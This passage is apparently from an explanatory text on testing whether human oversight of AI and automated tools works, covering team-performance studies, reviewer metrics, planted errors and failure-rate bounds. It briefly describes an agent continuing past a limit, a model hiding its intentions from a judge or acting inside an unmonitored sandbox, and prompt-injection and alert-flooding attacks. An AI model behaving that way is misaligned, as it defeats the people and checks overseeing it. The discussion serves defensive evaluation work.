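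Better inference of what the user wants would help much less with an agent that recognizes a limit and continues anyway. A separate judge can still help, because it can block an action whatever the agent's reason. But Trębacz and colleagues caution that a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which their judge doesn't monitor. As with security tools, limits built into the agent's permissions are more dependable. If the agent's account on the shared server can't delete branches or change access rights, the shared copies are safe from that account whether the agent misunderstands the user or ignores her.

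## Testing whether a division of control works

Permissions limit what an AI agent can do, but they don't show whether the person approving its remaining actions helps. The same doubt applies to an analyst who checks a security tool and a driver who supervises a car. A designer can test this by comparing the team's performance with that of the person alone and the machine alone, then looking at what the person did when the machine was wrong.

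### Three conditions on the same cases

A basic test compares the person alone, the machine alone, and the two together. Suppose analysts judge 80% of alerts correctly by themselves and 88% with a tool's advice, while the tool judges 92% correctly by itself. The advice helps the analysts, but their decisions are still less accurate than the tool's own. A company that didn't test the tool alone would see only the improvement from 80% to 88%, and would probably conclude that the partnership works.

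All three conditions should use the same cases, because a difference between last month's alerts and this month's could be mistaken for a difference between methods. Nobody should judge the same case twice, so testers usually randomly assign people to groups.

Testers can safely run a security tool in the machine-alone condition by giving it recorded alerts and logging what it would have done. Recordings don't work for a robot arm or a car, because people steer differently once the machine starts to help, so those tests need a simulator or a live trial.

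### When teams beat the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that had all three conditions. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and gave 370 separate results.

They measured each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Compared with people alone, teams had a g of +0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team did better than about 74% of people working alone. But compared with the better of the person and the machine, teams did worse:

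| Experiments | Team compared with the better partner (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 |
| Person better than machine | +0.46 |
| Machine better than person | −0.54 |

The gain for creating content is based on only 34 results and so could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Approving a disconnection means choosing between set options, while drafting an incident report means creating content. The analysts who kept most of their AI assistant's text but often rejected its verdicts fit this pattern.

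One research group's experiments illustrate the last two rows. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. With pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI again scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine, which would make a human check least reliable on tasks where the machine most outperforms people.

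The average loss may be slightly exaggerated. Even if a person and a machine are equally good, chance will put one ahead in any given experiment, and the team is then compared with the higher score. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect.

In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each partner in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, which could be due to chance. The meta-analysis therefore provides evidence mostly about people reviewing a machine's advice, and much less about other ways to divide control.

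### What stronger models changed

The same researchers later studied generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to search for studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35). Teams did better when the person and the machine handled different parts of the task, although these comparisons can't show that the division caused the improvement.

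Only 171 of the results, about 9%, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the second figure is based on much less evidence than the first. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Two other studies from 2026 examined why combining people and models adds so little. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions that involved factual knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time. A rule that chose between its answer and the human majority's, based on how confident each was, raised this to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence did little to identify those questions.

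The researchers then showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions where its confidence was lowest. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from accepting correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, people's accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that help can make people worse at catching errors. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including AI agents' plans that might be unsafe. Groups of three voted on each item and, without help, were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model.

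When people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers, with reasons, the groups' overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong by itself fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When they instead had help from Google's Gemini, which broke each task into parts, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove the help caused the changes. Still, the pattern matches the phishing trial, in which analysts missed far more attacks after an AI agent had wrongly cleared them.

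### How a good average can hide a useless check

Suppose a security tool proposes 1,000 server disconnections, of which 950 are correct and 50 are mistaken. As in the earlier example, a correct disconnection is worth +10 to the company, a mistaken one is worth −50, and leaving a server connected is worth 0. One reviewer approves every proposal. Another reads each proposal, stops 30 of the mistaken disconnections and wrongly refuses 40 of the correct ones.

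| | Approves everything | Reads each proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 95% | 94% |
| Mistakes stopped, out of 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Good disconnections refused, out of 950 | 0 | 40 |
| Total value | 7,000 | 8,100 |

The first reviewer is more accurate but adds nothing. The second is worth 1,100 more, minus the cost of the time spent reading. A company that reported only the percentage of correct decisions would reward the first reviewer.

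### What to record

The second reviewer's results already contain the most important counts:

- interventions that were needed and made (30);
- interventions that were needed and missed (20);
- interventions made needlessly (40).

This reviewer's overrides were worthwhile even though just 30 of the 70 (43%) were right, because a mistaken disconnection does five times as much harm as a needless refusal. Judging overrides therefore requires knowing both how often they are right and how much harm each kind of error does.

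A test should measure both the mistakes a reviewer stops and the reviewer's needless refusals, because a reviewer can stop more mistakes just by refusing more often. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, distinguishes between the ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones and the tendency to call a bag dangerous. If a warning makes a reviewer nervous, it will raise both rates without improving the reviewer's judgement.

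An independent expert should also judge which interventions were needed, with more time than the reviewer had and without knowing what the reviewer chose. The expert should examine a random sample of approved actions as well as the refused ones, because a mistake that nobody noticed leaves no complaint or incident report.

The best measure of time to act is the share of interventions that came soon enough to help. If a theft takes ten minutes, an average response time of six minutes could still include many responses that took fifteen, too late to stop the theft.

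Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental and physical demands, its time pressure, their own performance, and their effort and frustration. Workload also affects the other measurements. In a four-month field study that Buser describes, baggage screeners worked for up to an hour at a time, and they detected fewer threats as the session went on only when they had to inspect many images per minute. A test during a quiet period may therefore miss problems that appear during busy ones.

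Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. To measure it with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), a tester stops a simulated task without warning, hides the display and asks factual questions. The tester might ask an analyst which machines the tool has isolated, which account the intruder is using, and what the tool will do if nobody responds. The tester then compares the answers with the simulator's records.

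In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) used both methods with 60 people who played a search game alongside an AI-controlled aircraft. The researchers paused each four-minute round three times to ask questions such as where the two aircraft were and how much damage each had taken. Each person answered 48 questions over four rounds. One group had read a description of the AI, one had practised with it, and one had done neither. The groups had similar scores and situation awareness, but those who had practised reported more effort and frustration, which the game's score alone would not have shown.

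SAGAT measures whether people could follow events, but not whether they would have acted on what they knew. It also can't be used during a real attack, and people who expect questions may watch more closely than usual.

### Planted errors

Real mistakes may be too rare to show whether a reviewer is still paying attention, so a tester can plant some and check whether the reviewer catches them. Bono's false phishing verdicts and the dangerous commands that Anthropic inserted into coding sessions were one-off tests of this kind, whereas airports run such tests every day.

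Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the system shows that the threat was planted, and the screener checks the bag's image again with the threat removed. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years.

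One study examined how many images it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one. About 100 per person gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. That is enough for a first indication. A decision with consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, calls for a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

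The researchers also compared these scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items, and those who did better on planted images also did better on the covert tests. This is good evidence that planted errors measure a real skill. But scores were higher on planted images than on the covert tests, so a screener who catches 90% of planted threats will probably catch a smaller share of real ones.

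One reason may be that some planted images look fake. Screeners may also learn to recognize images they have seen before, which could explain part of the rise in scores over the four years. And planting threats changes the behaviour it is meant to measure, because people are more likely to notice a threat when threats are more common. At this airport, 2.9% of images contained a planted threat. If the airport stopped planting them, its old scores would no longer show how attentive the screeners were.

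A security tool could plant a request to isolate a healthy machine and discard any approval without acting on it. Suppose one request in 50 is planted and an analyst answers 40 a day. That analyst would take 125 working days to answer 100 planted requests. Five analysts would together answer 100 in 25 days, which is enough to estimate how well the team performs but not to rank its members. The tester should vary the planted requests and include some difficult ones, or the analysts will learn to spot them.

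### Proving that failures are rare

A system that never fails during a test may still fail later. If the chance of failure in each independent trial is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e⁻³ is about 0.05. The upper bound is therefore about 3/n, which gives the 6% figure for MIT's 50 simulated left turns.

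To show that a security tool wrongly isolates fewer than one healthy machine in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 harmless events after which the tool correctly left the machine alone. With one failure, it needs about 4,700 events in total, and with two, about 6,300. The company should set the number of events beforehand, because a tester who keeps extending the test until the result looks good will pass too many bad tools.

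A false alarm rate of one in 1,000 would still be far too high for the detector that monitors a million events a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 harmless events with no false alarms, and that network produces that many events in about seven hours. But the events may not be independent. If 200,000 come from the same backup program, they mostly show that the detector handles that program well. Missed attacks are harder to test for, because showing that the detector misses fewer than one in 100 takes about 300 attacks with none missed, and few companies have that many real examples.

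Showing that autonomous cars have a death rate below one per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles of driving without a death. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that it would take 275 million miles to demonstrate the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far. Waymo's driverless cars have only recently approached that distance.

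Proving that a car is safer than human drivers can take much longer, because the test has to distinguish two similar rates. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate that it would take 5 billion miles of driving to show a 20% improvement in the death rate. It also argues that RAND and others used a statistical method that is inaccurate when there are very few crashes, so the exact figure is debatable.

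These calculations also assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same, but a software update can introduce a fault that none of the earlier miles could have revealed. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, a researcher calls this assumption "invariance of everything". The researcher still defends the calculation, because a claim that lacks enough evidence even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic. The researcher adds that engineers already have reasons to trust parts of a car before it reaches the road, and that these reasons, if sound, can reduce the test distance needed.

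### Attackers who choose the cases

The 3/n rule also assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones, and an attacker has good reason to make them different. Suppose a security tool always ignores data hidden in one unusual type of file, which appears in one event in 100,000. The tool has a 97% chance of passing a test of 3,000 ordinary events without revealing the flaw. An attacker who discovers the flaw can use that type of file every time, and the tool will miss every theft. The test result was accurate for ordinary traffic, but it does not predict how often the tool will fail against this attacker.

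An attacker can also exploit the person. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after answering many requests, so an intruder might trigger dozens of harmless alerts before the real attack. A test that presents alerts in random order would rarely produce that sequence.

Companies can hire people, often called a red team, to attack their systems, or use software to do it. These simulated attackers look for the tool's weak points, so they can find in days a flaw that might never appear in a random sample. They can also test the whole arrangement, including whether the analyst notices the attack and whether the command to isolate a machine works. Buser and colleagues similarly note that covert tests at airports also cover bag searches and pat-downs, which planted X-ray images can't.

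A successful simulated attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that none does. For the 720 planted-instruction attacks that failed against Claude in auto mode, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.4%, but only for independent attempts of the same kind. The bound doesn't cover an attacker who has a better idea or a month longer to work. The covert tests at the airport are limited in the same way because the 79% detection rate depends on which items the auditors chose and how well they hid them.

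A report of such a test should state how much time the attackers had, what they knew about the defences, and whether they could change their approach after a failure. If they find a weakness and the company repairs it, they should try again with full knowledge of the repair, because repeating the original attack would show only that the company had blocked that method.
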